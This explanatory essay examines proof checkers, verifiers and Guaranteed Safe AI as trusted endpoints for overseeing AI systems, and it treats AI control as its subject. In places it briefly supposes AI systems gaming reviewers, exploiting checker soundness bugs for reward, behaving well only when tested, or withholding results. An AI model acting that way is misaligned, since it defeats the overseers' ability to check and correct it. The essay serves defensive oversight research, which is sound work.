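# Proof Checkers, Verifiers and Other Non-Agentic Tools as Stopping Points for the AI Oversight Regress

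## The oversight regress and the tools that might end it

The oversight regress is the problem that each AI system used to help oversee another needs an overseer of its own. It arises when people give an AI system more work than they can review. They can use a second AI system to review the work, but then they depend on its judgment, and they have no more time or skill to check the reviewer than they had to check the original work. A third AI system assigned to check the reviewer would also need to be checked.

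The shortage of human review is already visible in software. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve, and concludes that checking is falling behind output. Researchers have proposed several ways of using AI to help with review, known as scalable oversight. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate an AI system's work with help from assistants they trained earlier on easier tasks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) raises the old question "who verifies the verifier?" about all such schemes.

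One possible answer is a tool that does not need watching in the way an AI agent does. A non-agentic tool returns an answer to an input and does not choose its outputs to bring about an outcome. Examples include a pocket calculator and a proof checker, a program that checks that each line of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. If people could hand enough of the checking to tools like these, the chain of overseers would end.

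### What a helper adds

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, gives the need for help a mathematical form. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described regulation as a game played on a table. A source of disturbances picks a row, the regulator sees it and responds by picking a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. Ashby required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if the regulator never changes its response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes.

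Take 64 kinds of disturbance and 8 responses. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so at most 8 times in the whole table, and the regulator has 64 rows to deal with. At least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes must therefore occur, however well the regulator plays. (If only one outcome is acceptable, at least 56 of the 64 disturbances end in some other one.) Counting variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, turns the division into a subtraction:

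$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Here $V_O$ is the variety of outcomes, $V_D$ is the variety of disturbances and $V_R$ is the variety of responses. The example gives 6 − 3 = 3 bits. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

Now suppose the regulator is a person, and give that person a helper with 8 settings of its own. Together they have 8 × 8 = 64 combined responses, or 3 + 3 = 6 bits, and the floor falls to a single outcome. That is the arithmetical case for AI help, and it assumes that the helper picks the right setting every time. Ashby also proved a version of the law for probabilities, which covers helpers that make mistakes. Rearranged a little, it reads

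$$H(O) \ge H(D) - [H(R) - H(R \mid D)]$$

where $H(D)$ is the uncertainty about the disturbance, $H(R)$ the uncertainty about the response, and $H(R \mid D)$ whatever uncertainty about the response remains once one knows the disturbance. Only the difference in the brackets lowers the floor. A helper that picks settings at random adds nothing. Suppose instead that all 64 disturbances are equally likely and that the helper picks the fitting setting nine times in ten, and otherwise one of the other seven at random. Its 3 bits shrink to about 2.25.

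The formula also misses a worse case, in which a helper predictably picks a harmful setting. That helper still counts for its full 3 bits, because the brackets measure how closely responses follow disturbances, and the inequality does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) deals with this outside the law. It separates what a system can do from what it will do, counts only the latter as variety, and also requires that helpers with goals of their own be sufficiently aligned with whoever deploys them. It notes that enforcing this alignment usually narrows what the helper can do. An overseer who wants the extra bits therefore takes on a new oversight task, which is to establish that the helper is accurate and is working towards the right end.

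Ashby's condition fails whenever one response sends many disturbances to the same outcome, an exception that matters a great deal for checking tools. If each outcome appears *k* times in its column, the floor drops by a further log *k*; with *k* = 4 in the example above, it is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 bit. A veto is the extreme case. Blocking an action leads to "nothing happened" whatever the action would have done, so a gate with only two responses, allow and block, can stop any number of different harms. It can do so trivially by blocking everything, but a useful gate has to tell which actions to block, and it is limited more by that ability than by the number of its responses. A proof checker is a two-response gate, since it either accepts or rejects.

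Several papers from 2026 apply Ashby's law to AI systems, but their equations mostly support weaker claims than the prose makes. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". Writing *A* for the agents' behaviour and *O* for the oversight system, they require $H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O)$. But the right-hand side is the information that *O* carries about *A*, which can never exceed $H(O)$, so the inequality holds for any two discrete variables, even if a supervisor approves and rejects by tossing a coin. Their other condition, which can fail, requires human variety multiplied by a gain *G* to at least equal the agents' variety. *G* represents aids such as automated triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. The condition has no term for errors by these aids, so a triage system that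 loses a tenth of the serious alerts could count for as much as a perfect one. It also makes no allowance for outcomes that people are happy to tolerate.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Ashby's law of requisite variety to an agent coping with its surroundings. It requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the whole environment, which drops Ashby's condition and counts every distinguishable state of the world as a disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this strong form, giving the example of a bacterium that gets by in a complicated environment with two actions, moving more or moving less.

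Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, consider an allow-or-deny gate and measure how many classes of disturbance it can tell apart. This is a sensible measure for a gate, but it is not the response variety in Ashby's law. They also assume that the variety of the AI system's behaviour is $\log_2(1 + MS)$, where *M* is the size of the task space and *S* is the share of it that the system covers. From this they derive a bound on the cost of gating that grows with the logarithm of *M*. They concede in an appendix that measured audit costs grow as a power of scope, and that no measurement shows logarithmic growth.

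The law is therefore a good reason to expect unaided overseers to run out of responses, but it does not yet provide a usable figure for how much help they need.

### Three ways a regress can go

The oversight regress can be compared with a much older one in philosophy. If only beliefs that rest on reasons can justify other beliefs, each reason needs another reason. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three possible outcomes: an infinite regress, an ungrounded belief, or a circle. This is called Agrippa's trilemma. Each outcome has defenders, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* classifies by the chains of reasons they accept. Foundationalists accept chains that end, coherentists accept chains that circle back, and infinitists accept chains that continue forever without repeating.

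Gumbau Mezquita argues that a tower of AI supervisors never ends. On this argument, a supervisor that audits everything a general AI system might do must be just as general, able to carry out any computation and to rewrite itself. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The supervisor is itself such a system, so the top of any finite tower is uncertified. This theorem does not cover a proof checker, which is a fixed program that judges the one proof it is given rather than everything another system might do. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that weaker supervisors see only a fragment of the behaviour and can miss a violation outside it. That objection does apply to a proof checker, but the theorem does not settle whether the fragment can be large enough to matter.

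When AI systems check one another in a circle, some pairings are more useful than others. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave identical records, and only one of them has drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can certify both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. In their everyday example, rereading a paper cannot reveal whether a work in its bibliography exists, because that is a fact about the published literature. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar result for evaluators in general, which is that an extra monitor sharpens the evaluation only if it distinguishes two inputs that all the existing monitors confuse.

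The remaining option is to stop the regress. This is easier for an overseer than for a foundationalist, who has the hard task of explaining why some beliefs need no support. The overseer's last link can have plenty of support, as long as none of it comes from another AI system that needs overseeing. For example, the last link may be a program that people have read, proved something about, or used for decades. The overseen system must also have no way of altering the last link. Li and Lu insist on this independence and cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose safety interlock failed after the manufacturer moved it into the machine's own software.

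The standard that the tool applies has to come from outside the tool. Li and colleagues cite Gödel and Turing on this point. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians can add a statement of its consistency as an axiom, but the stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either. Any proof checker therefore relies on axioms that people accepted on other grounds. It also relies on a specification, a formal statement of what a system or theorem must satisfy, which somebody had to choose.

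### Dispositions, design and checkable output

People can trust a helper because of the dispositions it acquired in training, because of its design, or because they can check its output.

People who trust a language model to review code are trusting its trained dispositions. It did well on tests, so they expect it to do well on the job. This trust is weak because it relies on evaluations, which somebody has to run. Mahran proves that an examinee that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and more, can pass itself off as the evaluator's equal. A pass therefore establishes a minimum for what the model can discern, but no maximum. Certifying the evaluator would require a more discerning evaluator, so the regress returns.

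Trust in design works differently, because programmers wrote the steps, other people can read them, and the steps determine what the program does. Telukunta and colleagues say that in classical automation, certifying the artefact certifies the behaviour, and that this does not hold for agents. This overstates the case for ordinary software, which is full of bugs, but the contrast is real because nobody can read a neural network's weights the way they can read a program.

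Checkable output requires the least trust in the helper that produces it. If someone claims that 8,051 is not prime because 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone who can multiply can confirm it, even if the factors were found by luck or by an AI system with bad intentions. The pair of factors is a certificate, a written artefact that lets a simple program confirm an answer however it was found. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. People still have to trust the design of the checking program, but that program is small and easier to understand than the large, opaque system whose output it checks.

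A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from its rules, and complete if it accepts everything that does. For oversight, accepting a false result (a failure of soundness) is usually much worse than rejecting a correct one (a failure of completeness). But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For checking the factors of 8,051, that might be one calculator. For a theorem, it includes the checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, and the hardware they run on.

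### Which tools have which properties

A tool can easily be non-agentic, deterministic or formally checkable without being all three, but writers on this subject often assume that a tool with one of these properties has the others.

A weather model that generates fifty random forecasts of a storm's track is non-agentic because it has no goals. But it is not deterministic, since a second run gives fifty different tracks, and none of its forecasts comes with a proof.

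Developers can make an AI agent built on a language model deterministic by having the model always choose the most probable next word (greedy decoding). Mahran observes that this uses no random seed, so the same input gives the same reply. The agent still pursues the same goals, and the emails it writes are no easier to verify.

An agent can produce formally checkable output even if it has goals and behaves unpredictably. An AI system that searches for proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing machine-checked proofs), may sample its attempts at random and may have many kinds of goals. Lean checks the resulting proof in the same way regardless of either.

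The tools that people propose as stopping points differ in where trust in them rests.

| Tool | What it does | Where trust rests |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Design, mainly of the kernel, the small program that checks every step |
| SMT solver | Decides whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied | The output, where a certificate comes with it; otherwise the design of a large program |
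| Static analyser | Looks for a class of errors in program code without running it | Design: the argument that its approximations miss nothing, and the code that carries it out |
| Trained predictor | Returns a forecast or a probability | Training, and tests of past accuracy |
| Interpretability tool | Reads a neural network's internal activations and reports what they represent | Mostly training, and the examples that went into it |

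SMT solvers don't fit neatly into this scheme, because some of their answers are easier to check than others. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, a solver returns x = 7, y = 3, which anyone can check by substitution. Asked for a whole number with 2x = 7, it reports that there is none, which leaves nothing to substitute. The user then has to trust the solver unless it also produces a proof that a separate program can check. This second kind of answer is often the one that matters for safety, because "no input makes this program fail" is a claim that something does not exist.

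A sound static analyser clears only programs that are free of the error it checks for, but as a result it also flags some harmless ones. Makers of industrial analysers often give up soundness deliberately to reduce false alarms, so passing static analysis does not by itself show that a program is free of the error.

Trained predictors include Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and forecast without acting. Such predictors may lack goals, but training has to produce that result and people have to show that it did.

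Interpretability tools are easy to misclassify because trust in them can rest on training even when they are deterministic and have no goals. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Anyone can repeat its arithmetic, but the claim that a high reading means deception depends on the labelled examples behind it. The same is true of the labels people attach to the features that a sparse autoencoder picks out.

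Researchers hold five views on the oversight regress. Some think the chain of oversight can stop at a small proof checker. Others, more ambitiously, want to prove that an AI system itself is safe relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's environment. A third group would rather stop at a trained predictor without goals. Critics of proof argue that it moves the problem into the specification and the world model. A fifth group would rely on many independent checks instead of a single stopping point.

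## The case for stopping at a small proof checker

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued in March 2026 that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Finding a proof can take years of work or a huge computer search, and sometimes a new idea. A program can check a formal proof just by comparing each line with a short list of rules, without needing to understand the idea behind it. People could then let AI systems of any ability write proofs while trusting only a program short enough to read.

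Unlike a human reviewer, the checker also doesn't have to improve as the AI systems do, because it checks a million-line proof by the same rules as a student's exercise.

### A checker with three rules

Take a logic in which → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". X and Y stand for any statements, and there are three rules:

- Detach: from X and X → Y, write Y.
- Strike: from X ∨ Y and ¬X, write Y.
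- Widen: from X, write X ∨ Y.

Let p be "the road is closed", q "the bus is running" and r "Ann walks". This is a five-line proof that Ann walks:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | Given |
| 2 | p → ¬q | Given |
| 3 | q ∨ r | Given |
| 4 | ¬q | Detach, lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | r | Strike, lines 3 and 4 |

A Python function that checks one line fits in a dozen lines of code:

```
def step_ok(line, rule, cited, givens):
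    if rule == "given":
        return line in givens
    if rule == "detach":      # from X and X → Y, write Y
        x, imp = cited
        return imp == ("→", x, line)
    if rule == "strike":      # from X ∨ Y and ¬X, write Y
        either, neg = cited
        return neg[0] == "¬" and either == ("∨", neg[1], line)
    if rule == "widen":       # from X, write X ∨ Y
        return line[0] == "∨" and line[1] == cited[0]
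    return False
```

A loop calls this function on each line of the proof, from the top. Each line can cite only earlier lines that have passed, because otherwise a proof could be circular.

At line 4, the function joins line 1 and line 4 with an arrow, which gives p → ¬q, and compares the result with line 2. They match, so the line passes. If someone changes line 4 to q, "the bus is running", the function builds p → q, which differs from line 2 by one symbol, and the checker rejects the proof.

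The three givens come from outside the checker, which cannot test whether they are true. If Ann owns a car, line 3 may be false, and so may the conclusion. The checker also rejects some correct conclusions. If a writer skips line 4 and goes straight to r, the conclusion is correct, but no single rule produces it from the earlier lines, so the writer has to put the missing line back.

Real checkers follow the same plan. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes one with a function for each rule and another that walks over the whole proof, about 800 lines of Lisp in all. Its version of Widen also checks that the added alternative is a well-formed formula, which the toy does not do.

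### What one bad rule does

If the programmer forgets the test `neg[0] == "¬"` in Strike, the function no longer checks that the second cited line is a negation, so a proof can cite the same line twice. Widen turns the given statement p into p ∨ False, where False is a statement that is never true. Strike then yields False when the proof cites that line twice.

Once the checker accepts a proof of False, the correct rules are enough to prove anything, which logicians call explosion. Widen turns False into False ∨ X, for any X. Logics normally have ¬False as an axiom, so Strike then gives X. If X is "this program never deletes a file", the checker will accept a proof of X and also a proof of its negation.

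Appel, Michael and colleagues give an even shorter example in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003). In their notation for defining logics, one careless declaration can introduce a constant that counts as a proof of every formula, and a single line then proves False. They conclude that we must trust the rules of the logic as much as the program that applies them.

How much a bug like this matters depends on who is using the checker. A mathematician with a correct argument will probably never trigger it. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might try millions of odd constructions, and it needs to find the flaw only once because it can reuse the same few lines at the top of every later proof. People have found soundness bugs in the kernels of real proof assistants. The case for a small checker therefore depends on people getting a few hundred or a few thousand lines exactly right,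 which is at least a manageable amount of code.

### Keeping the rest of the system out of the trusted part

A usable proof assistant is much bigger than the toy. It has a parser, libraries and many tactics, which are programs that search for proofs or fill in routine steps. Designers have two main ways to ensure that errors in this extra code cannot produce a false theorem.

Robin Milner and his collaborators introduced one of them over forty years ago in the Edinburgh LCF system. Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, explains that LCF treats a theorem as a special type of data that other code can create only by calling the kernel's functions, one for each rule of the logic. In the toy logic, a kernel function for Strike would take the theorems q ∨ r and ¬q and return the theorem r. No function would turn the bare text "r" into a theorem. Even if a tactic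 is full of bugs or written by an AI system, the worst it can do is fail or return a theorem other than the one the user wanted. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle all work this way.

The other design has the prover write out its whole proof for a separate, simple program to check. A prover that can do this meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Davis and Myreen point out that the prover then doesn't have to be reliable and can be built for speed, for example as a huge program running on a GPU cluster. Lean and Rocq broadly follow this pattern, since their tactics build a proof that the kernel checks afterwards. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, favors this design for teaching, partly because students can print a proof, store it, replay it, or damage it on purpose to test whether the checker detects the damage.

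Each design has drawbacks. An LCF system can discard the steps of a proof once it has the theorem, which saves memory but leaves nothing for anyone else to check unless the system keeps a log. It also relies on the programming language to protect the theorem type. Davis and Myreen estimate that the source code for such a language is 15 to 50 megabytes, whereas the kernel is at most a few thousand lines. Written-out proofs avoid that dependence but can become enormous. In Milawa, the prover that Davis and Myreen studied, the proof that every element of a list is smaller than the list itself occupies 4.7 million memory cells.

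The written-out proof seems the better choice for overseeing an AI system, because the overseer can check it on a machine that the AI system has never touched. This gives the checker the independence that the final step of oversight needs.

Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that Lean users can write programs that add a "theorem" to Lean's records without calling the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by running all the stored proofs through the kernel. According to the Lean manual, the tool still assumes that the stored files have the right structure.

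### Programs that arrive with their own proofs

Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to software from strangers. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, the supplier's compiler or whatever produced the proof.

Appel and colleagues wanted to know how small the trusted part of such a system could be, so they built one for the Sparc processor. They described the processor as a relation between states, meaning the contents of the registers and memory, in which each legal instruction leads from one state to the next. They deliberately gave no next state for an illegal instruction or an attempt to read or write outside the permitted memory. A program is then safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, every state it can reach has a next state.

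Appel and colleagues needed fewer than 2,700 lines for the whole trusted part. They compared this with several systems for running Java programs, whose trusted parts had 50,000 to 200,000 lines, and with an earlier proof-carrying system that needed 36,000. They also cited a finding that the first web browsers able to run Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 200,000 lines would contain more than sixty such bugs, and even 2,700 lines would contain about one. The rate is probably too high for a checker that people read closely, but it shows that small size alone does not guarantee correctness.

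Other checkers are of a similar size, or smaller. The smallest in this table is for Metamath, a proof language with very simple rules.

| Checker | Trusted lines | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| A Metamath checker in Python | About 350 | The checker |
| HOL Light | About 400 | The kernel |
| Milawa | 1,700 | The kernel, including the 800-line proof checker |
| Appel and colleagues' checker | Under 2,700 | The checker, and 1,865 lines that define the logic, the processor and safety |
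| nanoda, a checker for Lean | Under 5,000 | The checker |

The counts are not quite comparable. Only Appel and colleagues include the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, and these make up more than two thirds of their total. Anyone using HOL Light to prove something about a Sparc processor would also have to trust a description of the processor. Most of the counts also leave out the compiler. Appel and colleagues addressed this omission by avoiding software libraries and keeping their checker small enough for people to inspect in machine language.

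### Is checking really easier?

In the toy logic, checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Widen can add any Y, so someone looking for a proof has infinitely many possible next lines, while the checker makes one or two comparisons per line.

The gap between writing proofs and checking them is also large in practice. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, an independent checker for Lean, and ran it on Lean's own code, its extended standard library and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, which many people built over years. Lean4Lean checked everything in 59 minutes on one thread of a laptop processor, compared with 45 minutes for Lean's own kernel.

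Lean's rules are richer than the toy's. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions compute to the same thing, and it may have to run the computation to find out. Carneiro calls the worst-case amount of computation "galactically large" and gives an example on which the process never ends. Lean4Lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls, which is safe because it then rejects the proof. De Moura's claim thus holds only as an observation about the proofs that people and machines actually write. A hostile prover could waste the checker's time, but this alone would not get a false theorem accepted.

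### Checking the checker

People can read a short program and still miss a mistake in it, so some researchers have tried to prove that their checkers are sound. Davis and Myreen divide the job into parts: the logic must prove only true statements, the checker's source code must follow the logic, and the machine must run the source code correctly.

Milawa's verification reaches closest to machine code, and it can also be extended in an unusual way. Its kernel accepts only the most basic steps, so its proofs are extremely long. The user can replace the kernel's proof checker with a more capable one, but the current checker must first accept a proof that every formula provable in the new checker also has a proof in basic steps. Davis and Myreen call this condition the fidelity claim.

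The Level 2 checker, for example, can turn "A or B" into "B or A" in one step. This is legitimate because the basic rules get there as well:

1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A (a basic rule allows this for any A)
3. B ∨ A (another basic rule, called Cut, applied to lines 1 and 2)

Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts like this one. Proving its fidelity claim took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proof, most of it groundwork for the later levels. Level 11, the last, can carry out whole proof searches as a single step. To show the benefit of higher levels, Davis and Myreen built one fairly difficult proof at each level. They had to stop the Level 1 attempt after it had used 25 gigabytes of memory. The check took almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11.

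On his website for Milawa, Davis sums up the reasoning as trust passing from the simplest checker to the second, then to the third, and so on. At every level a weaker checker verifies a stronger one, which is possible because someone has stated the stronger checker's reliability as a theorem. When AI systems oversee one another, by contrast, the reviewer usually has to be about as capable as the system under review.

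Davis and Myreen used a different prover, HOL4, to verify everything below the ladder. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700-line kernel follows it, and that the 8,200 lines of machine code that run the kernel do so correctly. Together, these results mean that Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this, so they ran Milawa through its whole ladder, which took five days. Milawa and the software that runs it took about four person-years to develop and verify.

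The work turned up two minor bugs in the kernel, neither of which seemed to allow a false proof. But the kernel was meant to be obviously correct, and many careful people had read it. Two errors had even appeared in print, in Davis's dissertation. This is fairly good evidence that reading a short program is not enough to establish that it is correct.

Davis and Myreen acknowledge that a sceptic could still doubt their result. HOL4 or the software beneath it might have a bug. Their mathematical model of the processor might be wrong, or the physical chip might not match it. Milawa also relies on the operating system for input, output and protection from other programs. Finally, Davis and Myreen might have made a mistake in defining what it means for a formula to be true.

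Candle extends this kind of proof to a more widely used type of prover. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program. The latest version of CakeML compiles through eight intermediate languages and targets six kinds of processor. People who use LCF provers write their own programs while the prover is running, a problem that Candle's developers had to deal with and that Milawa mostly avoids.

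Such a program can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem. Abrahamsson and his co-authors solved this by giving the kernel a separate output channel. They proved that everything on that channel follows from the rules of higher-order logic, the logic of the HOL provers, whatever code the user adds within a few simple restrictions. The journal version, *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025), states the guarantee for the machine code that runs. An overseer who uses Candle to check an AI system's work should therefore read that channel and ignore anything the AI system's code prints elsewhere. Like Milawa's, the proof was done in HOL4 and depends on HOL4 being sound.

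Lean has the least complete proof of the three. Lean (2026) lists AWS, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users and also lists several independent kernels, but the kernel that ships with it is an unverified C++ program. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean so that he could prove things about it, and it closely follows the C++ kernel's methods. In the TYPES 2025 version of his paper, he reports a proof that the main functions for checking an expression work correctly, given a fixed collection of earlier definitions and theorems.

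Carneiro had not yet proved that it is safe to add a new definition or theorem to that collection. He considers this the most significant gap, because nobody can use a kernel without adding them. He also still had to cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define things such as the natural numbers, and to prove that an expression has essentially only one type. He had published a proof of that last property in 2019, but it contained an error, and he now lists the property as a conjecture that he believes. He has other grounds for thinking the logic sound, but he needs the property to prove the checker correct. A failed proof in this unfinished work has already led him to a soundness bug in Lean, which has since been fixed.

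### The limit from Gödel's theorem

None of these projects can remove the need to trust some logic. A proof that a checker accepts only true statements also proves that its logic is consistent, since an inconsistent logic would prove false statements. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a full soundness proof must use assumptions that the checker's logic lacks.

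A checker's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent logic proves everything, including the statement that it is consistent.

Researchers get round the limit by working in a stronger system. John Harrison, who created HOL Light, added an axiom to higher-order logic and used the stronger logic to prove the ordinary one consistent. He also used the ordinary logic to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed. Davis and Myreen had an easier task because Milawa's logic is already weaker than HOL4's. In earlier work on Lean 3, Carneiro assumed the standard axioms of set theory plus the existence of certain very large infinite sets, which those axioms cannot prove to exist.

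The theorem does not rule out Milawa's ladder, because fidelity is a weaker claim than soundness. A new checker is faithful if it proves nothing that the old one couldn't. If the basic logic were inconsistent, every level above it would be inconsistent too, but all the fidelity claims would still be true.

So proof systems have a regress too, and people have to end it by accepting some axioms. This seems much less worrying than the regress of AI overseers, because the axioms are few, public and fixed, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for contradictions in them. Davis and Myreen regard the soundness of the logic as perhaps the easiest part of the problem. A bug in the kernel, the compiler or the operating system is far more likely to cause a false theorem than an unsound logic is.

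### How much variety a checker adds

A sound proof checker can only accept or reject, yet it stops every faulty proof, however many it receives, without breaking Ashby's law of requisite variety. An AI reviewer that wrongly approved only one bad proof in 10,000 would have an excellent record, but it would still let through about a hundred out of a million bad proofs. A system that learned what the reviewer misses would get even more through.

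With a checker, the overseer also does not need to establish that the AI system writing the proofs is accurate and well-intentioned. The system could still withhold a proof it has found, because the checker can only check submitted proofs.

All of this holds only for the statement that the checker receives. Appel and colleagues say that the supplier of a program must provide the proof but not the theorem, because a hostile supplier would choose an irrelevant or empty theorem. Even a well-chosen theorem covers only some of the ways a program can go wrong. Theirs rules out illegal instructions and forbidden uses of memory, so a payroll program that avoids both would pass even if it paid everyone the wrong amount.

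Ashby's table gives a rough measure of this. Suppose a program can have any one of 64 kinds of fault, each with its own bad outcome, which makes 6 bits of variety. If the theorem excludes 16 of them, the checker replaces those 16 outcomes with a single one, "refused". Together with the other 48, that leaves 49 outcomes, or about 5.6 bits. A theorem that excluded 60 kinds of fault would leave 5 outcomes, or about 2.3 bits. The checker is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the theorem that somebody wrote for it.

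## The case for proving an AI system safe

Suppose an AI system writes a controller for the valve that fills a town's water tank. A proof checker can confirm that the controller never crashes and always returns a valve setting between 0 and 1. But the town mostly cares whether the tank overflows or runs dry, which also depends on the pipes, the rain and how much water people use. Some researchers want to prove statements about the tank as well as the code.

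*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the goal of proving an AI system safe its name and its standard form. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a numerical bound, showing how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

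The case for proving an AI system safe starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A driverless car that covers a million miles without help probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, but this is weak evidence, since a car with exactly that rate would do the same about 37% of the time. Even a good estimate may become wrong if human drivers grow more aggressive around driverless cars. An AI system that could recognise tests might also behave well only during them.

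Dalrymple and his co-authors compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports mathematical modelling more than formal proof, because bridge engineers relied on calculations and safety margins rather than machine-checked proofs.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales are separate, so level 5 for a world model is not equivalent to level 5 for a verifier.

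| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
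| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
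| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
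| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, they consider level 9 sufficient, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof too long for people to read.

One system can combine several levels, such as a precise model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest defining a set of possible behaviours instead and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. For the water tank, the model could allow households to use any amount that the pipes can carry. This removes the need to predict demand but makes safety harder to prove.

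Specifications can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state formally that a car must keep its distance from other objects, even though nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian for the car's vision network. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to state formally, because it needs a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens after someone takes the advice.

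### From a proposal to a release

Engineers start with a world model of the tank. Let *x* be the water level's distance from its target, in centimetres. Each minute, a random disturbance *w* shifts the level. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 cm, whatever happened before. The tank leaves its safe region if the level is ever 100 cm or more from the target. The specification allows at most a 1% probability that this happens within the next hour.

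The AI system proposes to correct half of the deviation every minute. In the model, the level then follows

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{2} + w_t$$

The AI system also submits a certificate, which is a danger score $V(x) = x^2/10{,}000$. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region. Halving the deviation divides the score by four, and the disturbance adds 1/10,000 on average:

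$$E[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] = \frac{V(x_t)}{4} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The score therefore rises by at most 1/10,000 per minute on average. If we add an allowance of 1/10,000 for every minute left in the hour, the total never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. If a supermartingale can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Similarly, a gambler who starts with 0.6p, never borrows and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 0.6% chance of ever holding £1. If the tank starts at its target level, the total starts at 60/10,000, or 0.6%. This is below the 1% limit, so the verifier releases the controller for an hour.

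The verifier only has to check that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and that it rises no faster than the certificate allows.

If the AI system proposes to run the same controller for a whole day under the same limit, the bound becomes 1,440/10,000, or 14.4%, and the verifier rejects the proposal. The controller may still be safe for a day, but this certificate does not prove it. Suppose the engineers also know that no disturbance exceeds 10 cm in a minute. A deviation of at most 20 cm then stays within 20 cm, because 20/2 + 10 = 20. Under this additional assumption, a tank that starts at its target level can never leave the safe region, however long the controller runs.

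Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest approving systems for short periods because this makes verification simpler. But twenty-four hourly approvals, each allowing a 1% risk, could together allow a risk of about 21% over a day, so whoever sets the hourly limit has to account for the accumulated risk.

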